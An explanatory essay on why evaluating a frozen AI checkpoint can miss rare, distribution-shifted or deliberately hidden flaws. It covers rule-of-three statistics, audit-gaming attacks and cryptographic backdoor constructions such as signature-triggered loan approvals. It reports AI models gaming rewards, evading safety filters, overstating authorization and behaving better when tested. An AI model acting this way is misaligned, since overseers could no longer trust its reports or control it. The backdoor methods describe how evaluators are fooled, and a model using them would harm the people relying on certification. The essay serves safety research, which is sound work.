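# Certifying a Frozen AI Model: What Evaluation Misses Stays in the Weights

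## What it means to certify a frozen model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, store what they have learned in billions of numbers called weights. When a user types a request, a computer uses the request and the weights to calculate probabilities for the next word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights determine how a model tends to respond, though each answer also depends partly on chance. To train a model, the developer runs it on large amounts of text and on practice tasks, adjusting the weights in small steps to improve the results. Developers save many copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to release.

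The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 blog post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual path to release: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the weights, so that evaluators and later users deal with the same object. The model then learns nothing from its conversations. Developers use the feedback they collect to train a later version, which they evaluate in turn. They freeze models for technical as well as safety reasons. Models that learn new tasks tend to lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static.

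A certificate is any formal finding that a named checkpoint is fit for release, whoever issues it. For most general-purpose models, the issuer is the developer. In a typical case, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 itself, took advice from outside testers, and made its own decision to launch, according to its *System Card* (2026). Governments have a weaker role. The American scheme for early access to models with strong hacking abilities is voluntary and gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers share them. For a time Washington asked American developers not to share theirs, but it has since dropped that request, according to The Straits Times' *US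 reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For some other products, including many medical devices, a regulator decides whether they can be sold.

### Two claims in one certificate

Certifying a model means making two claims. The identity claim is that the model in use is the one the evaluators tested. The safety claim is that the tested model has none of the flaws the certificate is meant to rule out. A flaw here is a disposition in the weights, which may show only for certain inputs or in certain situations. The inputs or situations that bring it out are its trigger.

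Let θ₀ be the weights at the time of testing and θₜ the weights in use at a later time t. The identity claim is that θₜ = θ₀. The safety claim is about P(y | x, θ₀), the probability that a model with the tested weights answers input x with output y. It holds if the probability of a harmful output is acceptably low for the inputs that users will send. Freezing guarantees the identity claim for as long as the freeze lasts, but it doesn't affect whether θ₀ was safe to begin with. The evidence for safety comes entirely from the evaluation, which covers a sample of possible inputs and, for each, a sample of possible outputs.

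The two claims are easy to confuse, and the Oxford post does so slightly when it describes the evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. That is correct if "valid" means that the results still describe the model in use. But if the evaluators overlooked something in January, their report is just as incomplete in June.

### How far freezing secures the identity claim

Freezing a model does not ensure that evaluators tested the same checkpoint that users get. Anthropic evaluated the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, except where noted in the system card, and OpenAI gave the outside evaluator METR (2026) the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists cases where testers worked with other versions. The British institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, and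 the biosecurity group SecureBio spent eight days testing two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Findings about an early snapshot apply to the released model only if the remaining training did not change the relevant behavior, and someone would have to check that.

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, objects that developers usually apply the original model's evaluation to the compressed build without retesting it, although an evaluation holds only for the build that was tested. His own data arguably matter more for the safety claim than this objection does. In *QuantiBias* (2026), the study behind the article, the model Qwen3.6-27B refused harmful requests and avoided stereotypes in multiple-choice questions almost perfectly,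 yet volunteered a stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. This gap appeared at every level of precision, and whether compression widened it depended on which AI judge scored the answers. Testing the exact build that users receive would therefore have missed the problem if the test covered only refusals and multiple-choice questions.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming which model a company is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their compressed versions. Accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 percent, about the same as guessing, although classifiers of the same type distinguish entirely different models about 98 percent of the time. A dishonest provider could also recognize audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Secure hardware that proves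 which weights are running might solve these problems, but providers would have to adopt it. Existing checks can also wrongly implicate an honest provider. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that they compare a service with one reference configuration, so a legitimate change in how the provider runs its model can look like a substitution.

### The weights and the system around them

Users interact with a system that combines a model's weights with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools the model can use, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the software that serves the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Fable, the version for general use, adds safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users. The two products therefore have different risks, and a finding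 about one may not hold for the other.

The system can also change while the weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering; a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that users resumed after a break; and a new line in the system prompt had capped the length of its answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights were unaffected. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the new prompt line. A later, broader set of tests included one on which two models scored 3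 percent lower with the line.

Flaws are generally easier to fix in the system than in the weights. The Oxford post compares the weights with retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Someone can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A filter may stop a flaw from reaching users, but the flaw stays in the weights and can reappear in any product that runs them without the filter.

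### The case for freezing

The best argument for freezing a model comes from considering the alternative. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot. In evaluation before release, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known software vulnerabilities, and follows standard security guidelines in the code it writes, so it passes. If its weights are frozen, developers and users have the same model for months. Its documentation stays accurate, everyone knows which version a report refers to, and if it causes harm, an investigator can examine the exact model responsible.

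Suppose instead that CodeBot learns during deployment, with its weights changing whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Conversations with security researchers might make it better at attacking software than it was when evaluators tested it. Its refusals might also weaken, since many people who push back against a refusal have legitimate reasons, and a model rewarded for satisfying them would learn to give way. It might also learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave more carefully in tests. All of this could happen without an attacker. The training that made CodeBot refuse malware is stored in the same weights that keep changing, and nothing protects it. Responsibility for harm would also be harder to assign, because the harm could come from the original training, from what the model learned later, or from both. Continuous testing is not an obvious solution,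 because CodeBot could learn from the tests how to pass them.

Something close to the learning CodeBot already exists. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer from users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction, convert users' responses into rewards, adjust the weights, run tests, and deploy the new checkpoint if the results are good. Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties. It issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers were discarding those examples. It also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected the rewards in both cases. This supports the worry about drift, but it also counts somewhat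 against freezing, because continued training let the developers remove the bad habits quickly.

A compressed model accumulates test reports, safety reviews and perhaps an external sign-off, all of which refer to one exact file. If the model learns after release, it loses this certification, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, consider a bigger problem than the computing time. Their method writes new facts only into the rounding gaps that compression leaves, so anyone can recover the original file bit for bit and use it for comparison. They do not claim that the original validation carries over to the updated model, which behaves differently.

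*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI agents should keep learning in use, raises a serious objection to freezing. It grants that a fixed model seems safer because developers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures beforehand, but argues that the world changes around the model, which then either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. Language models can't be tested exhaustively anyway, since, as the Oxford post concedes, nobody can test every prompt. The remaining case for freezing, which concerns the identity claim, is still substantial because freezing lets developers know what they have tested and keep it.

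### A flaw the tests missed

Suppose the frozen CodeBot writes secure code for every framework the evaluators tried, but in projects using an older payment library they didn't test, it tends to omit a check that whoever requests a refund owns the account. CodeBot passes in January. In July its weights are identical, so everything the evaluators measured still holds, but it also still tends to omit the refund check. Every company that uses CodeBot with that library is exposed to the same flaw, because they all run copies of the same weights. A programmer who notices can fix her own project, but CodeBot will be just as likely to omit the check the next day. The Oxford post lists a mistake that survives a hundred corrections among the drawbacks of frozen models.

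The flaw, like the certificate, lasts until the developer replaces or withdraws the checkpoint. Somebody has to discover the flaw before it can prompt the developer to do either. What the law requires of developers after approval varies by product. The damage may grow even though the weights do not change. If the payment library becomes popular in April, a trigger that was rare during testing becomes common in use. Freezing prevents the model from improving or deteriorating, whereas a CodeBot that kept learning might have lost the flaw by July, kept it, or acquired a worse one.

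The chance that evaluators will find such a flaw depends on what kind it is. It could be an ordinary, unintended error that occurs rarely. CodeBot might sometimes get the library wrong because the training data contained few good examples of it, and testers who try enough relevant inputs will eventually find the error. But rates can be very low. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. A random sample of a thousand completions from that traffic would most likely have contained no cases.

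The flaw could also be a backdoor. Someone with access to the training data might have added examples that teach CodeBot to drop the refund check whenever a particular comment appears in the file. Because the attacker picks the trigger, they can choose one that no tester would think of, and more ordinary testing then helps very little.

The remaining possibility is latent misalignment, a tendency, hidden under ordinary testing, to act against the intentions of developers or users. CodeBot might skip tedious security checks and report the job complete whenever nothing suggests that anyone will review the work. Even though no one planted this behavior, tests could miss it systematically because someone always reviews the work in a test. The boundary between latent misalignment and rare errors is not sharp. The behavior Anthropic observed in Mythos 5.1 was rare, but it also involved getting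 around restrictions to finish a task.

In some cases the trigger may be a change to the weights. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, study models that pass every test of their outputs and then misbehave after further training. *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away* summarizes this work as showing that a model can look perfectly aligned and become arbitrarily misaligned after one small adjustment of its weights. Freezing offers some protection against this kind of flaw, as long as everyone who holds a copy of the weights leaves them unchanged. A developer can no longer ensure that once it has published the weights for download.

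## How much a finite number of passed tests can prove

A long run of passed tests puts a limit on how often a model fails. Suppose a model fails any one test with probability p, and the tests are independent random samples of how people will use it. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the highest p at which n passes in a row would still be plausible. Statisticians usually set the threshold for plausibility at 5 percent, so the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

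This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without the complication, a surgeon can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below about 3 percent.

If a language model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 uses. If people use the model 10 million times a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. The limit is not certain either, since a model that failed at exactly this rate would have a 5 percent chance of passing all 10,000 tests.

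The same arithmetic gives the miss rate, the probability that an evaluation passes a model with a given flaw. The table assumes that the evaluation detects the flaw every time it appears in a test.

| How often the flaw shows | Chance that it appears in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Appearances per day in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
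| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3 million | 10 |

A flaw that appears once in a million uses therefore has a 99 percent chance of going undetected in testing. Users would encounter it about ten times a day for as long as the frozen checkpoint stayed in service.

### What counts as a test, and as a failure

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication, failure rate times number of uses, to several language models. The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure, and either GPT-OSS or Gemma can come out as the less reliable of the two. GPT-OSS gave incoherent answers 6.1 percent of the time and Gemma almost never did, but Gemma was much more likely to answer requests it should have refused.

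The experiment collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. Repeating a prompt is useful because a model's answers vary by chance, but it can't reveal a flaw that none of the 90 prompts can trigger. For the rule of three, 9,000 answers to 90 prompts are therefore much weaker evidence than 9,000 separate samples of real use. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that two prompts with no failures so far may have quite different failure probabilities. It proposes using a first, shallow round of testing to learn which kinds of prompt tend to fail, then concentrating the remaining tests on those.

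This can work if failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on problems generated from templates and found that failures were concentrated at a few numerical values, while the names and places in the problems hardly mattered. Some combinations of model and template produced no failures within the testing budget. The upper limit on their failure rate was 5.3 per million, which would still allow 53 failures a day in the example above.

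### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. Civil aviation has required that catastrophic failures of critical systems occur less than once in a billion hours, but it is hard to prove that a system meets this requirement. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not think the requirement excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

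In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to prove a system's reliability by testing. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission and treated it as a black box, checking only its outputs. Running a single copy, testers would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

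One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and its removal improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

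Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident a person should be in a program that has run without failure. If the person starts with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of it running for another t₀ hours is therefore one half. By the same reasoning, a language model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure has an even chance of getting through its next 10,000 uses without one, and at 10 million uses a day, those take less than a minute and a half.

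Few evaluators start with no opinion, and a justified belief that the model is reliable would improve the odds. But the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one example, an observer who tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million must practically have believed this before testing. A developer's good record is also weaker support than it may seem. If all ten earlier products met the requirement, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives the eleventh an 11/12 probability of meeting it, and only if it resembles the others.

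Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument after about 20 years and agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They also denied ever having proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. But they pointed out that as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the outputs are judged correctly. The judge of a language model's outputs is often another model. If that model doesn't recognize a certain kind of harmful answer, running more tests with the same judge won't catch it.

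### When tests do not resemble use

The argument so far applies to tests that are random samples of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that if tests are not sampled this way, reliability measured in testing is weak evidence of reliability in operation. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the resulting error can be.

Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain a flaw's trigger, and δ the share of inputs in real use that do. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then bought by someone who drives only in a snowy region. Here ε is small and δ is close to 1. Let L be the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive evaluator draws m independent inputs from the test distribution, sees only the outputs, and estimates the average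 harm the model will cause in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, there are models for which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares a safe model with a flawed one that behaves identically unless the trigger is present. A random test can distinguish them only if it contains the trigger, which happens with probability at most ε, so the probability that m tests all fail to distinguish them is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. In use, the average harm the two models cause differs by at least δL. An estimate of that harm on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values is off by at least δL/2. If the two models are equally likely at the outset, an evaluator whose tests have not distinguished them will be on the wrong side at least half the time. Multiplying δL/2 by one half and by (1 − ε)ᵐ gives the bound.

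CodeBot's missing refund check gives a numerical example. Suppose the older payment library that triggers the omission appears in one test input in a million but now appears in 1 percent of real use. Suppose also that CodeBot omits the check every time the library appears and that each omission counts as full harm, so L = 1. Ten thousand tests will all pass with 99 percent probability. The bound is then (0.01/4) × 0.99, or about 0.0025, which corresponds to an error of 25,000 uses a day. CodeBot would actually omit the check 100,000 times a day, while the rule of three, applied as if the tests were representative, would put the limit at 3,000.

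With three million tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ falls to 0.05 and the bound almost disappears. This is partly because the proof allows only two possible models, so an evaluator who sees the flaw once knows which model it is and how much harm it will do. A real evaluator who discovered the missing refund check would still have to learn how many customers use the library.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Srivastava says explicitly that it does not show that typical trained models are like this. Its most demanding assumption is that the flawed model gives no hint of the flaw unless the trigger is present. A real CodeBot that mishandled one payment library might well make similar mistakes with others, which testers could investigate. Srivastava also assumes that the two models never give the same answer to a trigger input, but this makes the evaluator's task easier, so the bound does not depend on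 it.

Evaluators can also choose each input in light of earlier answers. The worst-case bound is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), which no longer contains δ and comes to only two or three uses a day for CodeBot. Because this bound is so low, the proof allows such evaluators to succeed, but it doesn't show that they will. Someone who thought of trying old payment libraries could find the refund flaw in an afternoon. A flaw that even a clever search can't find has to be hidden on purpose, and the proofs for that case rely on cryptography.

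White-box access lets evaluators inspect a model's weights and internal activity, which changes how many test inputs they need. Srivastava considers a probe that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger condition is active. The probe's quality γ is the share of trigger inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. With such a probe, evaluators need at most (18/(γ²r²)) ln(12/η) inputs to estimate average harm to within r, with a probability of error of at most η. This number doesn't depend on how often the trigger appears in testing. For γ = 0.8, r = 0.01 and η = 0.05, it is about 1.5 million.

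But the evaluator needs this many inputs from real use, as well as the same number from the test distribution. With inputs from real use, even black-box testing would hit CodeBot's trigger about once in a hundred tries. If evaluators can recognize harm in the outputs, the inequality behind Srivastava's proof implies that about 18,000 such inputs would give the same precision without a probe. His theorem therefore supports obtaining realistic inputs at least as much as it supports looking inside the model. It also assumes a probe of known accuracy, which is hard to build for a trigger that nobody has identified.

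### Tests the developer has seen

Even tests that match real use can mislead if the developer knows them in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines certification schemes in which a company proves to an auditor that its model meets a standard without revealing the model. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that prevents it from swapping the model later. It then supplies a mathematical proof that the committed model reaches, say, 95 percent accuracy on the audit data. This is strong evidence that the certified model is the one the company committed to, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe if the company saw the audit data before committing.

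In this attack, the company puts the audit examples into its training data with the correct answers and surrounds each with nearly identical examples that have wrong answers. It then trains the model honestly on this data. The resulting model is right about the audit examples and wrong almost everywhere else. One such model scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on fresh samples from the same source. An insurer could use the method to pass an accuracy audit with a model that rejects most valid claims. A variant produced models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible outside it. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data regularly missed the manipulation.

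The main experiments used decision trees, simple models that classify an input through a series of threshold questions, on six public datasets with records such as credit histories. Only preliminary experiments extended the attack to neural networks, so we can infer little about language models from the size of the gap. The weakness in the procedure is more general, since six of the nine earlier certification schemes the team examined were at least partly vulnerable. Questions from a public benchmark can also end up in a company's training data without any intent to cheat.

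Luck and colleagues propose that the company commit to a frozen model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample of test questions. The company then proves how the model performs on that sample. With 10,000 fresh examples, the auditor can ensure that a model whose error rate exceeds the required level by more than 4 percentage points has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. With 40,000 examples, the margin shrinks to 2 points. Each audit needs new examples because the company may learn the old ones.

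This restores the independence that the rule of three requires. It does not correct for a sample drawn from the wrong population, and a margin of 2 points is far too wide to detect a flaw that appears once in a million uses.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If evaluators can't run enough tests to see a rare failure, they may be able to extrapolate from how close the model comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. A single answer either contains the harmful behavior or doesn't, but each prompt has a probability q of producing it, which can be measurable even when it is small. Evaluators can calculate q for a specific answer from the model's word probabilities, or estimate it by sampling many answers.

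The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. It converts q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and assumes that among the riskiest prompts the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Evaluators fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be.

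Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. These are good results for so little data, but an error of a factor of ten could mean forecasting 300 failures a day when the true number is 3,000.

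The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the simulated deployments drew their prompts from the same source as the tests. The method also may not work for every kind of flaw, because it needs the riskiest test prompts to show some tendency toward the behavior. A backdoor that responds to one exact phrase may raise q almost to 1 for every prompt containing the phrase and leave it near zero for all others. If the test set lacked the phrase, its ten highest scores would then give no sign of the backdoor.

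Later methods try to produce the rare behavior more often and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each by how likely the original model was to give it. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior once. But each estimate covers only one prompt, so evaluators still have to know which prompts to try.

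This approach becomes inaccurate when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which covers errors in generated code, the estimates were worst where the amplified samples contained few of the target model's real failures. Most of these estimates were far too low, but some were far too high because a single rare failure dominated the calculation.

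In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviors without access to a model's internals. They define a series of increasingly extreme events, for instance answers that are long, then longer, then extremely long, and multiply the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate the probability of severely overlong answers, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers caution that the figures do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. The method also requires a behavior that comes in degrees, so it would not work for a missing refund check.

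*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that forecasts of its worst cases become more accurate. This training has to happen before the freeze because it changes the weights that the evaluators will certify.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. In Srivastava's terms, this brings ε close to δ for any trigger that current users already supply. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For 20 kinds of misbehavior, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after launch.

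The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in the tools available to the model, and less to changes in what users asked. The simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, although it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half.

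Realistic prompts also don't remove the limit set by sample size. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003 percent of replies. At 10 million uses a day, a behavior just below that threshold could occur almost 300 times a day. A flaw that appears once in a million uses is 30 times rarer than the threshold.

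## Proofs about flaws that are hidden on purpose

Random sampling misses rare flaws, but evaluators can also search for flaws deliberately or inspect the weights. Both approaches can fail against a well-made backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to construct backdoors that no efficient evaluation can detect. An evaluation is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

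"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company, Snoogle, to train a model that decides loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank's test doesn't reveal the backdoor because applications with the right changes almost never occur by chance.

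Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. If an efficient evaluation passes 95 percent of honestly trained models, it must therefore also pass, and so miss, almost exactly 95 percent of backdoored ones, since otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart.

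### A backdoor that testing cannot trigger

The first construction relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce a valid one for a new message.

Goldwasser and colleagues add such a check to an existing model h. The new model reads each input as three parts: most of the content (w), a single bit (y) and a string of n bits that might be a signature (σ). It answers

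(−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

For the loan model, +1 could mean approval and −1 rejection. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs the result with its secret key and writes the signature into the least significant digits. This changes at most n + 1 bits.

The backdoored model and the original give the same answer on any input without a valid signature. An evaluator who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature, so a clever search would fail just as random testing would. Reading the model's code wouldn't make such an input easier to find, but it might reveal the signature check, so the backdoor is undetectable only in black-box evaluation. It works with any model, and the proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is the basic assumption of cryptography.

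In CodeBot, the comment that triggers the missing refund check could contain a signature of the rest of the file. A company that found one of these comments could not use it to write a working comment for another file.

### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

The second construction is undetectable even in white-box evaluation. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes this guarantee as strictly stronger, because someone with the full model can also run every black-box test. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit i has a list of random weights gᵢ and a random shift bᵢ, and for an input x it computes

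cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the input's elements, each multiplied by its weight. The random weights never change. Training only sets how much each unit counts towards a final sum, whose sign is the model's decision.

An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret list of numbers k and draws weights that look normal, but for which ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of every cosine and so flips the decision. The attacker otherwise runs the prescribed algorithm on the client's data.

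To detect the backdoor, an evaluator would have to distinguish the attacker's weights from normally distributed random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume these problems are hard even for quantum computers. They give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative. Detecting this backdoor requires noticing slightly greater variation along one hidden direction, a problem called sparse PCA. The guarantees depend on both hardness assumptions, which are unproven.

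The lattice-based backdoor is well hidden, but its usefulness to an attacker is limited. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can obtain k by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's.

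Their own construction gives the attacker a real advantage and extends to deep networks. The first layer must be fixed and random and compress n input numbers into m, and the later layers must neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. The attacker chooses the first layer so that adding a secret vector to any input hardly changes the output, which could make a system treat two different images as the same. Even with unlimited computing power, an evaluator trying to tell a backdoored model from an honest one has an advantage of only about √(m/n). Honest models of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. An honest model and a backdoored one therefore differ mainly in what the trainer knows, which inspecting the weights could not reveal.

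### Robustness certificates and further training

A model is robust if small changes to an input don't change its answer. Suppose a training algorithm always produces perfectly robust models. An attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm can produce a model in which every input has a small change that reverses the answer, and no efficient test will distinguish this model from the robust ones. A certifier who examines only finished models must either approve the fragile model or reject robust ones too. Goldwasser and colleagues see this as a major obstacle to certifying robustness, whatever training methods researchers may develop. Black-box certifiers face it with every training algorithm, because the signature construction works on all of them, but white-box certifiers face it only with algorithms for which someone has found a white-box backdoor.

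In most natural versions of the construction, the bank can't damage a hidden backdoor's signature check by training the model a little more. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the model's results on the training examples. None of the bank's examples contains a valid signature, so the check rejects all of them, and would still do so if its weights changed slightly. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero in these versions.

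Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that an attacker can make any network immune to further training by running three copies of it side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote and never changes the result, so every gradient is zero and training leaves the weights unchanged. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and an inspector could easily notice three identical copies. The paper leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can also survive further training.

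### What poisoned data can hide

An attacker needs control of the training run or the weights to use these constructions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that someone who can only slip examples into the training data has fewer options.

Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker collects m inputs, labels each one according to V, and trains the model to misbehave on the triggers and behave normally on the rest. If this works, the model also misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs, so it has learned V from m labeled examples. A defender who has m labeled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and recover V with the same expected accuracy. If no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, as with a well-designed cryptographic rule, the attacker can't install it this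 way. A secret key doesn't help, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights): Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 percent. Under a hard rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the models and the reconstructions stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

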